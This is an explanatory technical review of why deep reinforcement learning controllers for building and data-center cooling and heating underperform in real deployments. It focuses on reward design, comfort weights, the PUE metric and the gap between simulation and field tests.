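# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers for building and data-center cooling and heating fail when deployed: rewards, hyperparameters and operating conditions

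## How a learned cooling and heating controller is built and installed

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps indoor air at a usable temperature, humidity and freshness. A data center's cooling plant is similar equipment that serves computers instead of people. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that HVAC in homes and commercial buildings causes about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions and costs on the order of a trillion dollars a year in energy bills. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put cooling at 30 to 40% of a typical data center's energy use in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

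Most cooling and heating equipment in buildings and data centers runs on fixed schedules and simple feedback loops. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), engineers instead train a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose the control actions that earn the highest numerical score. In simulation, these controllers often use less energy than conventional ones. Few have run a real plant, and some of those have failed, partly because of the equipment itself.

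### The plant

To cool a large building, fans blow warm room air over a coil, a bank of tubes with cold water inside. The air leaves cooler and drier, and the water leaves warmer. Pumps send that water to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine in the plant room, which cools it again, often to around 6 °C, and passes the heat to a second water loop. The second loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the outside air. Evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth), so towers cool less on humid days. When the weather is cold enough, some plants stop the chiller's compressor and use outside air to cool the water instead, which engineers call free cooling.

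The settings that use the least energy shift with the weather and the load, because saving power in one part of a cooling system can raise it in another. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. They found that making the water from the towers colder takes more tower power but lets the chillers run more efficiently, which can reduce total power. In mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of heat) but less at 800 tons. Fans add another trade-off. Das, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings*, note that the power of an air handler's fan rises with the cube of the airflow, so half the air takes about an eighth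 of the power.

The air handler is the central machine on the air side. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference an air handler that serves six classrooms and an office area at the British Columbia Institute of Technology. Dampers, which are movable plates in the ducts, set how much air leaves the building, enters it and recirculates. If a fraction x of the air comes from outdoors at temperature To and the rest returns from the rooms at Tr, the mixture's temperature is x·To + (1 − x)·Tr. For example, 20% outdoor air at 0 °C and 80% return air at 22 °C mix to 17.6 °C. The supply fan pulls the mixture through a filter and over a cooling coil and a heating coil. A valve on the heating coil sets how much hot water flows through it from the boiler. Ducts then carry the air to seven variable air volume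 (VAV) boxes, each with a damper that sets how much air its zone receives.

The simplest useful model of a zone treats it as one store of heat:

C · dT/dt = (To − T)/R + H + G

Here T is the zone temperature, C the heat the zone stores per degree, and R the resistance of the walls to heat flow. H is the heat that the HVAC system adds (negative when it cools), and G the heat from people, machines and sunlight. If C is 2 kWh per kelvin and 1 kW more heat enters than leaves, the zone warms by half a kelvin in an hour. Because buildings respond slowly, a controller can cool a room before the afternoon peak, but its mistakes also stay hidden for hours.

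A data center uses the same chain. Computer room air handlers pass the servers' heat to chilled water, and the chiller passes it on to the cooling tower, which releases it outdoors. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the chiller uses the most energy in this arrangement. Some sites instead put a compressor in each room unit and use no chilled water. Luo and colleagues observe that cooling demand in a commercial building can change often with occupancy, whereas in a Google data center it tends to be relatively stable.

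### The loops that hold the setpoints

A setpoint is a target value, such as 21 °C in a room or 6 °C in a water pipe. A feedback loop compares the measured value with the setpoint and moves a valve, damper or fan to reduce the difference. The simplest loop is the on/off thermostat, which in winter starts the heating when the temperature falls a set margin below the setpoint and stops it at the setpoint. The margin keeps the equipment from switching constantly and wearing out, but it usually lets the room temperature swing by 1.1 °C or more.

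A proportional loop opens the valve in proportion to the error. This ends the swing but leaves a permanent offset, because the valve holds its new position only while some error remains. An integral term, which accumulates the error over time, removes the offset. Most HVAC loops use both terms and are called PI loops. People often call them PID loops, but field engineers mostly leave the third, derivative term switched off because buildings respond slowly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues compared the types in a simulated heated zone. The on/off loop swung by about 1.7 K. After a 3 K drop in outdoor temperature, the proportional loop settled 0.33 K from its target, while the PI loop strayed by at most 0.19 K and came back.

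These loops can fail, and a learned controller that sits above them inherits their failures. If a PI loop stays active while the plant is off at night, its integral term keeps growing. In the same authors' simulation of an eight-hour shutdown, the accumulated error held the heating valve fully open after the restart, and the zone temperature overshot by more than 6 K. Loops can also disturb each other when several heating circuits share one supply. A valve that moves in one circuit changes the pressure in the others, their valves move in response, and all of them may keep oscillating. A simulator that assumes every loop reaches its setpoint does not model these failures.

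### Choosing setpoints or moving valves

A supervisory controller chooses setpoints and leaves the control loops to reach them, while a direct controller commands the valves, dampers, fans and compressors. Khabbazi and colleagues collected 206 tests of advanced controllers in real buildings and laboratories, and counted 148 that used supervisory control and 58 that used direct control.

Controllers that send setpoints are preferred because the existing loops keep working between the new controller's decisions. The building management system (BMS), the central software that gathers sensor data and sends commands, can also check a setpoint before any equipment receives it. In the plants that Luo and colleagues ran, the BMS could alter an action that failed its safety checks. The drawback is that the controller's effect depends on how well the loops below it track its setpoints. If a valve sticks,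 a new setpoint may change nothing.

In practice, one controller can do both. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a study on a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of a working data center, uses an agent that sets the chilled-water and supply-air temperature setpoints as well as fan speeds. Another data-center controller, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), commands fan speeds and valve openings on the server floor. Reinforcement learning can also tune the gains of an existing PID loop. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list this option alongside supervisory control, direct replacement of the loop, and hybrids with predictive control.

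### The control problem

Reinforcement learning describes control as a repeated exchange. At each control step the controller receives a state, which is a list of measurements. It outputs an action, the plant runs until the next step, and a reward function turns the result into a number. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of

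r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. With γ = 0.99 and a five-minute step the controller looks about eight hours ahead; with a fifteen-minute step, about a day.

In Luo and colleagues' controller for a real chiller plant, the state held 50 sensor values, including temperatures, flow rates and the on/off status of machines. The action had twelve components, a mix of setpoints and switches. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in the five-minute step, and the team handled limits on temperatures and flows separately, as constraints. Most researchers instead include discomfort in the reward, because common DRL algorithms do not readily accept constraints. The usual reward is minus the energy use minus w times the discomfort, where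 w, the comfort weight, converts discomfort into units of energy.

Khabbazi and colleagues report that most field tests of predictive control used steps of 5 to 60 minutes. Learned controllers work in the same range, but no single step length suits every action. Luo and colleagues found that a new water flow rate took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers take turns could change only every few weeks. They did not let the controller choose that order.

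The theory also assumes that the current state holds everything needed to predict the next one. This assumption routinely fails in buildings because heat stored in the walls affects the room for hours and few buildings measure it. A controller that receives only air temperature cannot distinguish a 22 °C room with warm walls from one with cold walls. Past measurements would help, but 91% of the studies in an earlier review of reinforcement learning for buildings, summarized by Khabbazi and colleagues, gave the controller no past states.

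### Four algorithms, and two ways to do without them

Most DRL algorithms estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the discounted sum of rewards expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. Training moves each estimate toward the sum of the reward just returned by the plant or simulator and the discount factor γ times the estimate for the next state. Most HVAC studies use one of four algorithms.

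- A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every entry in a fixed list of actions, and the policy takes the entry with the highest estimate. This suits on/off choices and short lists of setpoints, but twelve setpoints with ten levels each would already make a trillion combinations.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor network, which outputs continuous values such as a water temperature, together with a critic network, which estimates Q and so indicates how to adjust the actor. The actor gives the same output whenever the state is the same, so engineers add random noise during training to make it try alternatives.
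- Soft actor-critic (SAC) also pairs an actor with a critic, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over continuous actions, and training pays a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. The bonus drives exploration, and its size relative to the reward affects the policy that results.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, makes actions that did better than expected more probable, and limits how far a single update can move it. It handles both lists and continuous values, but it learns only from data that the latest policy has produced, so it usually needs many more simulated steps than DQN, DDPG or SAC.

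The usual alternative to a learned controller, and the baseline in most comparisons, is a rule-based controller, which uses fixed schedules, setpoints and feedback loops. In one experimental building that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, the supply air stays at 12.8 °C all year, and the heating setpoint is 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and 15.6 °C at night. Chiller plants use a Sequence of Operations, a program of rules for when each machine runs and at what setpoint. These rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but they are hard to write well for every combination of weather and load, and they suit the equipment less well as it ages.

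Model predictive control (MPC) instead uses a model of the building at every step to find the sequence of actions that minimizes predicted cost over a horizon, typically 2 to 24 hours, subject to limits on temperatures and equipment. It applies only the first action, then takes new measurements and plans again, so a model error affects one step before new data corrects the plan. Two-thirds of the MPC field papers used linear models, mostly the heat-store models described above, with one to three temperatures per zone.

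Model predictive control (MPC) solves its optimization problem while the plant runs, and it can include a temperature limit as an explicit constraint. Most of the computation for a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) policy happens during training. At each control step, the policy only evaluates a neural network, which takes little computing power, but any errors from training remain in the policy until someone retrains it.

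### From the simulator to the plant room

DRL needs a lot of training data, and a plant with a five-minute step yields only about 300 samples a day. A typical training run of a million steps would take nine and a half years on the real equipment, and the controller would take bad actions for much of that time. So engineers usually begin with a simulator. They may write one from physical equations in a program such as EnergyPlus, fit a small network of heat stores and resistances to measurements, or train a neural network on logged data. They calibrate the simulator by adjusting uncertain parameters until its temperatures and energy use match the building's records. They then train the policy in the simulator, compare it with a baseline there, and connect it to the BMS, where it typically sends setpoints to the existing control loops.

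For a radiant heating system in a Pittsburgh office building, a group led by Zhang automatically calibrated an EnergyPlus model and trained an actor-critic policy on it. Over 78 days on the real system, the policy used 16.7% less energy than a measured baseline.

Field studies of reinforcement learning controllers normally pre-train the controller in a simulator. Khabbazi and colleagues write that all the field papers in their review did so, but one paper on their list is an exception. Luo and colleagues had no simulator of their chiller plants and trained on plant data, first from the old rule-based controller and then from their own. The usual need for a simulator weakens a common argument for DRL, that it spares engineers the work of modeling a building. Das and colleagues also point out that physics-based models take a long time to develop, and that a policy that needs one beforehand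 has lost much of the advantage of being "model-free".

### How few controllers get there

Few projects reach the last step, a test on real equipment. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning for HVAC, and only 4% were field studies. They counted 638 reinforcement learning papers without a field test, including papers on older methods that don't use deep networks. Their review's opening graphic shows 16 reinforcement learning papers with a field test, but a later tally shows 14 because it lists two papers that tested both methods under MPC. Using the larger figure, about one in forty reinforcement learning papers included a field test, compared with one in twenty-five for MPC.

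Many of the tests were also short. Of the 14 papers that tested reinforcement learning alone, six report less than a week of operation and four report more than a month. The longest test ran for a year in a three-story building in Nashville. Of all the field papers, including those on MPC, 71% used protocols that may make their savings figures unreliable.

The pattern is similar for data centers, though the evidence is thinner. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of cooling control, job scheduling and carbon-aware computing. Of these, 18 relied only on simulation or replayed records, and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, and the paper's 95% interval for the simulation-only share is 46 to 82%.

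Both counts cover only published research, so they leave out companies that run learned controllers without publishing anything. Field tests have also continued since the HVAC review closed in mid-2025. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), for example, reports one in homes.

The resources required explain part of the gap. Researchers need access to a building's data and permission to control its equipment, and the work takes time. One MPC project in a commercial building, cited by Khabbazi and colleagues, took 239 person-days, 79 of them spent developing and integrating the model. Only 13 of the 104 field papers they cover report anything about the resources required. A DRL project that builds a simulator requires much the same modeling work, plus training.

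Engineers who do attempt this can run into problems at any stage. The reward may leave out something the operators care about, or the comfort weight may be so low that the policy saves energy by letting rooms go cold. A badly chosen learning rate or an unlucky random seed can produce a weak policy even when the design is sound. The policy may depend on simulator behavior that differs from the plant's, and the plant may then meet weather, server loads or building changes that were missing from the training data. Training on logged data instead is difficult because the logs of a fixed rule-based controller show little of what other actions would have done. If the policy keeps learning on site, it has to experiment on a working building. The limits and fallback controllers around the policy may be missing, or may override it so often that the old controller is effectively still running the system.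 A poor comparison, before or after installation, can hide any of these faults.

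## What the reward function measures and what it leaves out

Written as a formula, the usual HVAC reward described earlier is

r = −energy − w · discomfort

where w, the comfort weight, is the price of discomfort in energy. Anything outside these two terms counts for nothing in training, however much the operators care about it.

Researchers have not agreed on the details of the reward formula. In *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC control* (*Energy and Buildings*, December 2025), Eisuke Togashi reviewed 79 studies and found 68 different reward structures, with coefficients chosen by trial, according to *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026). Togashi also found that most formulas were specific to one problem and rarely transferable to other building types or climates, according to *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026).

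Almost every study uses its own reward formula, so readers can't directly compare scores from two studies, and a reported energy saving means little unless the study also reports the discomfort that came with it. Researchers who choose the formula's coefficients by trial adjust them until the simulated rooms look acceptable. The resulting values suit that simulator and weather but may not suit the real building.

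### Units and the price of a degree

If a plant draws 5,000 W while a room is 1 °C too cold, adding the two numbers gives 5,001, so discomfort hardly affects the total. Researchers therefore multiply each term by a scaling constant. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) uses the default reward of Sinergym, a public collection of simulated buildings, which scales both terms and then gives power a weight of ω and comfort a weight of 1 − ω. The paper treats the default ω of 0.5 as complete balance, provided the scaling factors are precise, but the choice of factors also affects the trade-off. With ω at 0.5, if discomfort is left in degrees, multiplying watts by 0.0001 makes 5,000 W count as much as half a degree, and multiplying by 0.001 makes it count as much as five degrees.

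Liebeskind and colleagues chose a scale that a building owner could check. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating, and divided its electricity use by a reference of 0.5 kWh per square meter per day, which is 96 kWh a day for this house, or a steady 4 kW. With w = 1, the reward penalizes a kelvin-hour of discomfort (one degree outside the allowed band for one hour) as much as 4 kWh of electricity use. With w = 0.1, the equivalent is 0.4 kWh.

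Raising the energy and comfort factors in a reward together can change a controller's results even when their ratio stays fixed, as happened with the DQN office controller in *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (2023). If the reward had only those two terms, the best policy would stay the same. But this reward also includes smooth operation, which probably counted for less once the other two factors were raised.

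### Which energy

A reward can measure kilowatt-hours, money, carbon or peak demand, and these can conflict. Suppose a building can preheat at night with 12 kWh at 10 cents per kWh, or heat in the evening with 10 kWh at 30 cents per kWh. A reward based on energy use favors heating in the evening, while one based on money favors preheating at night. Which option a carbon reward favors depends on which power stations are running at those times.

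Peak demand is harder to include in the reward. Many utilities charge commercial customers for their highest power draw of the month, and a monthly maximum is hard to split into rewards for each time step. A quarter-hour at 500 kW adds nothing to the demand charge if the month's peak so far is 520 kW, but adds a lot if it is 400 kW. A policy can respond to this only if its inputs include the peak so far.

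Zaregarizi and Yavari tested what happens when the reward leaves out the grid. They trained SAC agents on five simulated homes with air conditioners and batteries, using four different rewards and five random seeds each. An agent scored only on electricity use raised the daily peak to 1.46 times that of a rule-based controller, and ramping, the hour-to-hour change in load, to 2.4 times. A hand-designed reward that added terms for comfort and for consumption at expensive hours brought the peak 4% below the rule-based level. The energy-only agent also used 20% more electricity than the rule-based controller, even though its reward scored only electricity use. Training lasted only 50,000 steps, so part of the high peak may come from an undertrained policy.

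The energy term also depends on which machines the meter covers. In the Brussels house, a fan and a pump together draw about 530 W whenever the compressor runs, and Liebeskind and colleagues count them. If the reward counted only the compressor, running it gently all day would appear to use little energy, but the reward would omit the almost 13 kWh used by the fan and pump.

### Which discomfort, for whom and when

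The simplest discomfort term is the number of degrees outside a band. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a band of 20 to 26 °C and sums the deviations across eight zones. Other reward functions square the deviation or put it in an exponential. Four hours at half a degree too cold and one hour at two degrees too cold both get a linear penalty of 2. A squared penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, and an exponential one (e to the power of the deviation, minus 1) is about 2.6 and 6.4. The squared and exponential penalties therefore push the policy toward long, mild discomfort rather than short, severe discomfort.

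The reward in *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux et al., 2026) penalizes the squared distance from a target temperature, with no tolerance band around it. A policy therefore loses reward at 21.5 °C when the target is 21 °C, although few occupants would notice the difference.

Air temperature only partly determines how warm a person feels. The standard alternative is the predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula that estimates the average rating a group of people would give a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It uses air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. Designers usually have to assume values for some of these inputs. Zaregarizi and Yavari fixed the activity level and air speed, and used one clothing value for summer and another for winter.

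The PMV formula also lacked its most important input, indoor air temperature, because the simulator does not report it. The paper used outdoor temperature instead, which the controller cannot change, so that input gave the agent no information about the effect of its actions. The PMV reward did slightly worse on all five measures than a plain setpoint penalty with identical weights. Its cost was 15% above the rule-based controller's, compared with 11% for the setpoint penalty. The paper attributes the PMV reward's lead over two cruder rewards to comfort physics, but those rewards also put less weight on consumption at expensive hours, which could explain the difference by itself.

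Occupants can also supply the comfort signal directly. Zhang's group, which ran the radiant heating trial in a Pittsburgh office, used thermal preferences that occupants entered in a smartphone app, according to Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues in *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*.

In a building with several zones, the reward also needs a rule for combining their temperature deviations. If one of eight rooms is 4 °C too cold and the others are fine, the average deviation is 0.5 °C, the same as if every room were 0.5 °C off. Squaring the deviations before averaging gives 2 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so it protects the cold room better. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* lists the need to keep every zone comfortable, rather than the building on average, as an open gap for controllers in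 real buildings.

Most designers also reduce or drop the comfort penalty when nobody is in the building. Mulero Martínez and colleagues would remove it in an empty building and shrink it in a nearly empty one. The policy then needs to know when people will arrive, because floor heating takes hours to warm a room. In the Brussels house, a conventional PI controller had no advance information about the occupied hours, and half of its discomfort (29.3 of 59.1 K h) fell in the two hours after the allowed temperature band changed.

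A badly designed reward can let a policy avoid the comfort penalty by switching the HVAC system off. The reward in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) contains a flag that equals one only while the system is scheduled and active. If a flag like this multiplies the comfort penalty, the penalty disappears when the system is off. The flag is safe if the policy cannot switch the system off.

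### What policies do with the omissions

Conventional control rules protect a building in ways that nobody lists as objectives. One ventilation system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe opens its dampers in steps as carbon dioxide rises. As it falls, the system closes a step only after a further drop of 100 parts per million, so the dampers do not switch back and forth. A learned policy that replaces such a rule loses this protection unless the reward or a separate limit restores it.

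**Heating or cooling too little.** *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a production valve controller whose reward is designed to avoid this problem. The comfort penalty is zero while the room is within 0.5 °C of its target and reaches its worst value, −1, when the room is 2 °C off. The energy term penalizes consumption above a reference level but gives no credit for consumption below it, because a closed valve would then earn reward while the room became uncomfortable. The limit on the comfort penalty would have made this worse, because once the room was 2 °C off, further drift would add no penalty while the controller kept earning the credit.

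In winter, bringing in less outdoor air saves heat but makes the rooms stuffier. The mixture in the earlier example, with 20% outdoor air at 0 °C, must be heated by 4.4 °C to return to the rooms' 22 °C. With 5% outdoor air, it needs only 1.1 °C. A policy that controls the outdoor damper and is rewarded only for temperature and energy will close the damper as far as it can. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a reported incident, but *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* also lists the neglect of indoor air quality as a gap in the field. The reward in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* includes a penalty for high carbon dioxide levels and a larger one for severe levels. Smooth penalty terms start to lower the reward before a hard limit is reached, so the policy gets a signal as it approaches the limit.

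A cooling coil dries air only when it is cold enough for water to condense on it. Warmer chilled water saves chiller power but can leave the air damp, and a reward based only on energy and temperature does not penalize this. Mulero Martínez and colleagues describe work by Raman's group, which included humidity in the training objective. The controller kept temperature and humidity within limits but saved less energy than the group's model predictive controller. When a building is empty for long periods, the risk is condensation, frost or mold, and Mulero Martínez and colleagues suggest handling that with a fixed rule outside the reward.

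**Drafts.** The agent in *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024) learned to raise the supply air speed, which achieved the same predicted mean vote (PMV) with less cooling. It saved 6.16% more on energy costs than agents that controlled only supply air temperature. The paper presents this as superior intelligence, and moving air does cool people. But PMV describes the body as a whole, so it does not include discomfort from a draft on the neck. If the air felt drafty at the desks, the agent may have saved energy by exploiting this gap in the formula.

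Each start wears a compressor or burner. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that boilers that cycle too often lose efficiency and suffer early burner failure. A controller with a five-minute step can switch equipment on or off twelve times an hour, and a reward based only on energy and temperature doesn't penalize this. Mulero Martínez and colleagues propose including a charge for operating hours or on/off cycles in the energy cost. For example, if a $5,000 compressor lasts 100,000 starts, it loses 5 cents of value with each one. At 20 cents per kWh, the reward should then penalize each start as much as using 0.25 kWh of electricity. The policy also needs its previous action as an input to determine whether its next action would switch the equipment.

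With a comfort band of 20 to 26 °C, heating a room above 20 °C in winter uses energy without increasing the reward. The best policy under this formula therefore keeps rooms at 20 °C, where an open door or a sensor that reads half a degree high leaves them too cold. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their conventional controller a margin of 0.2 °C above the lower limit. A learned policy keeps such a margin only if its training includes enough disturbances that staying at the limit lowers its reward.

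A reward that stops at the end of the day counts heat drawn from the building as a saving. A 10 cm concrete floor in a 200 m² house holds about 11 kWh of heat per degree, so a policy that ends the day with the floor 2 °C cooler has drawn about 22 kWh that the plant must later replace. The Brussels study shows a related effect in MPC, which planned over 24 hours and assigned no value to heat left in the building after that. At low comfort weights the MPC did not heat at all, and it needed a higher weight than the learned controllers before it started heating.

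### Data centers and the ratio that improves as power rises

In a data center, the discomfort term protects machines. The relevant temperature is that of the air entering the racks, which ASHRAE, the engineering society behind many HVAC standards, recommends keeping between 18 and 27 °C. Operators also promise customers temperature limits in service agreements. The room's average temperature is a poor substitute for the inlet temperature, because hot exhaust air can flow back over the top of a rack and overheat its upper servers while the average stays acceptable.

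The industry's usual measure for the energy term is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of the site divided by the power of its IT equipment. A value of 1 would mean that all the site's power went to IT equipment. A learned controller can exploit a flaw in this measure. Servers contain fans that speed up when the incoming air is warmer, and the meters count those fans as IT equipment. By the cube law for fans described earlier, a fan that turns 26% faster draws twice the power.

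The numbers below are illustrative. Warmer supply air saves 50 kW of cooling but doubles the power of the server fans.

| | Cooler air | Warmer air |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 920 kW | 920 kW |
| Server fans | 80 kW | 160 kW |
| IT power | 1,000 kW | 1,080 kW |
| Cooling and other power | 400 kW | 350 kW |
| Total power | 1,400 kW | 1,430 kW |
| PUE | 1.40 | 1.32 |

PUE improves even though the site uses 30 kW more for the same computing. If the warmer air saved no cooling power, PUE would still fall to 1.37, because the extra fan power is added to both the total power and the IT power it is divided by. A policy trained to minimize PUE would raise the air temperature in both cases.

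Total power is a safer objective than PUE, and the data-center reward in *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds IT, chiller, air handler and pump power together. But most of that total is computing power, which varies with customers' jobs, so the reward changes mainly for reasons unrelated to cooling. Where servers report fan power separately, adding only that to the cooling power would avoid both this problem and the one with PUE. Li and colleagues still score their finished controllers by PUE, so their comparison cannot rule out savings of the kind in the table.

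### Rewards meant for more than one building

If every building needs its own hand-tuned reward, engineers at each new site must repeat the trial and error that Togashi found. Several groups have looked for a reward formula that carries over from one building to another.

Taboga and colleagues divide each building's energy use by a conventional controller's average use in the same building type and climate, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. They tried four energy weights on two types of simulated office. Raising the weight changed temperatures little in the medium office, but high weights in the small office produced a policy that turned the HVAC system off. With their squared temperature penalty and an energy weight of 5, running at the conventional controller's average power is penalized as much as a constant deviation of about 2.2 °C, so if a building stays within that range unheated,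 the reward is higher with the heating off. They settled on a weight of 0.5 because it produced no such policy in any building of a small test set. Normalization put the energy and temperature terms on a similar scale, but they still had to choose the weight by checking results.

Mulero Martínez and colleagues object to normalizing by fixed upper and lower limits because no limit defines when electricity is expensive. They would express the energy bill as a share of national income per head, adjusted for purchasing power. The same reward function would then penalize a $100 bill more heavily in a poorer country and adjust automatically for inflation. Their paper sets out requirements but reports no experiment.

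Climate changes the trade-off between comfort and energy cost even when the reward formula stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) used one linear reward in five cities. In London and New York, the gain in comfort over the default control roughly equaled the extra energy cost, while in the other three cities it was much larger. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, varied the reward weights with the outdoor temperature. They tested this on two emulated buildings from BOPTEST, a public set of detailed building models, which is too few to show that the rule generalizes.

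### Rewards written by language models

Li and colleagues use a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to write the reward function. Given a plain-English description of the cooling plant and the operator's goal, the model writes five candidate functions as program code. The system trains a policy on each candidate with the fewest and most servers expected and with the lowest and highest temperature limits expected. It then reports the temperature violations and energy results to the language model, which writes improved versions. After five rounds, the system uses the best function to train policies for many combinations of load and temperature limit. Another network learns from those policies to produce a suitable policy for a new combination without retraining.

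The group tested the full system in simulation on one server room, a second room with dehumidifiers, and the first room together with its outdoor plant. Average violations stayed between 0.01 and 0.19 °C. When a language model wrote the reward but the policy trained on a single combination, violations on the other combinations averaged between 1 and almost 9 °C. A simpler method, in which the language model wrote code for conventional PID control, came close to the full system. It kept violations to 0.36 °C or less, usually with a somewhat higher PUE.

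Testing candidates at the extremes helped in most cases. In the single server room, leaving that step out raised the average violation from 0.01 to 1.42 °C. But when the goal was to save water in the outdoor plant, leaving it out lowered the violation from 0.18 to 0.07 °C.

The only reward function printed in the paper has the weaknesses of hand-written rewards. It gives 1 point at the target temperature and subtracts a fifth of a point for each degree above or below it, although a server room that is too cool does not harm the servers. It uses the average air temperature of the zone, not the temperature at the rack inlets. If its power readings are in watts, it also subtracts half a point per 100 kW, and the total cannot fall below −1. Above 400 kW, the score would then be −1 at every temperature, and training would receive no signal. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe an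 upgrade that raises a room's heat load from 700 to 900 kW.

Zaregarizi and Yavari also warn that rewards written by language models are not guaranteed to meet comfort standards, and write that their results demonstrate this. But their experiment does not test such a reward, because its two weak rewards are simple formulas that they defined themselves as stand-ins.

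## The weight on comfort, and replacing it with a constraint

Suppose a house without heating settles 10 °C below its lower comfort limit. At every step, the reward subtracts an energy penalty of 0.1 for each degree that heating adds, and the comfort weight w for each degree below the limit. The table gives the reward per step for three ways of running the house.

| Weight w | No heating (10 °C too cold) | Some heating (5 °C too cold) | Held at the limit |
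|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.11 | −1.10 | −1.05 | −1.00 |

With a comfort weight w of 0.09, the best policy never heats, and with 0.11, it holds the house at the limit. Heating partway never beats both, because the reward at x degrees below the limit is −0.1·(10 − x) − w·x = −1 + (0.1 − w)·x. This is linear in x, so the best x is either 0 or 10. A change of 0.02 in the weight can therefore move the house by ten degrees, while raising the weight from 0.11 to 5 doesn't change the best policy.

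The threshold, 0.1 in this house, is the shadow price of the comfort limit, or what it costs to come one degree closer to meeting it. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) use shadow prices to compare penalties with strict limits in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* If the weight w on a linear penalty exceeds the shadow price, the penalty and the strict limit have the same best solution. If w is below the shadow price, the best solution under the penalty gives up comfort wherever comfort costs more than w.

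With a squared penalty, the policy changes gradually with the weight instead of jumping, but it always leaves the house too cold. In the same house, the temperature that earns the highest reward is 0.05/w degrees below the limit, where w is the weight. That is 5 °C below at a weight of 0.01 and 0.5 °C below at 0.1.

In a real building, the cost of raising the temperature by a degree varies from hour to hour. A heat pump needs more electricity per unit of heat in cold weather, and a floor heated hours before people return loses some of that heat before they arrive. As the comfort weight rises, heating becomes worthwhile first in the cheap hours and later in the expensive ones, so the jump spreads over a range of weights.

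### Twelve weights in a simulated house

Liebeskind and colleagues measured that range in the Brussels house from the previous section. The controller set the speed of a 15 kW heat pump every 15 minutes. The comfort band was centered on 22.5 °C and extended 0.5 to 3 °C to either side when the family was at home and 3 to 10 °C otherwise. Each training episode used newly drawn widths and shifted the switching times by up to an hour, so a policy could not succeed by learning one fixed schedule.

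The group trained SAC and DDPG at twelve weights between 0.02 and 2, after a separate hyperparameter search for each algorithm and weight. Each combination had five random seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers) and 1.2 million training steps, about 34 years of simulated operation. An MPC used the same weights. All the controllers ran through the same three 14-day test periods outside the summer.

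At the lowest comfort weights, the best choice was not to heat, and discomfort came to 2,390 K h, an average of about 7 °C outside the band over the fortnight. The MPC began to heat at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11. Energy use depended on the weight mainly between about 0.05 and 0.4.

Before training anything, an engineer can estimate where such a range begins. Wang and colleagues, who used the same simulated house, give its peak winter heating demand as about 80 W per square meter, or roughly 15 kW. If that peak corresponds to a 30 °C difference between indoors and outdoors, each degree of difference requires about 0.5 kW of heat. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity would draw 0.17 kW to supply it. A weight of 1 in this study equals 4 kWh per kelvin-hour, so the range should begin near a weight of 0.04. The temperature difference and the efficiency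 are assumptions, but the estimate is close to the weight at which energy use began to change.

Above a comfort weight of 0.4, each further reduction in discomfort took more energy. As the weight rose from 0.375 to 2, the learned controllers used 5 to 9% more energy and cut discomfort by a factor of about seven. Avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort took the house between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh in the steep part of the range, and up to 6.5 kWh between weights of 0.375 and 2.

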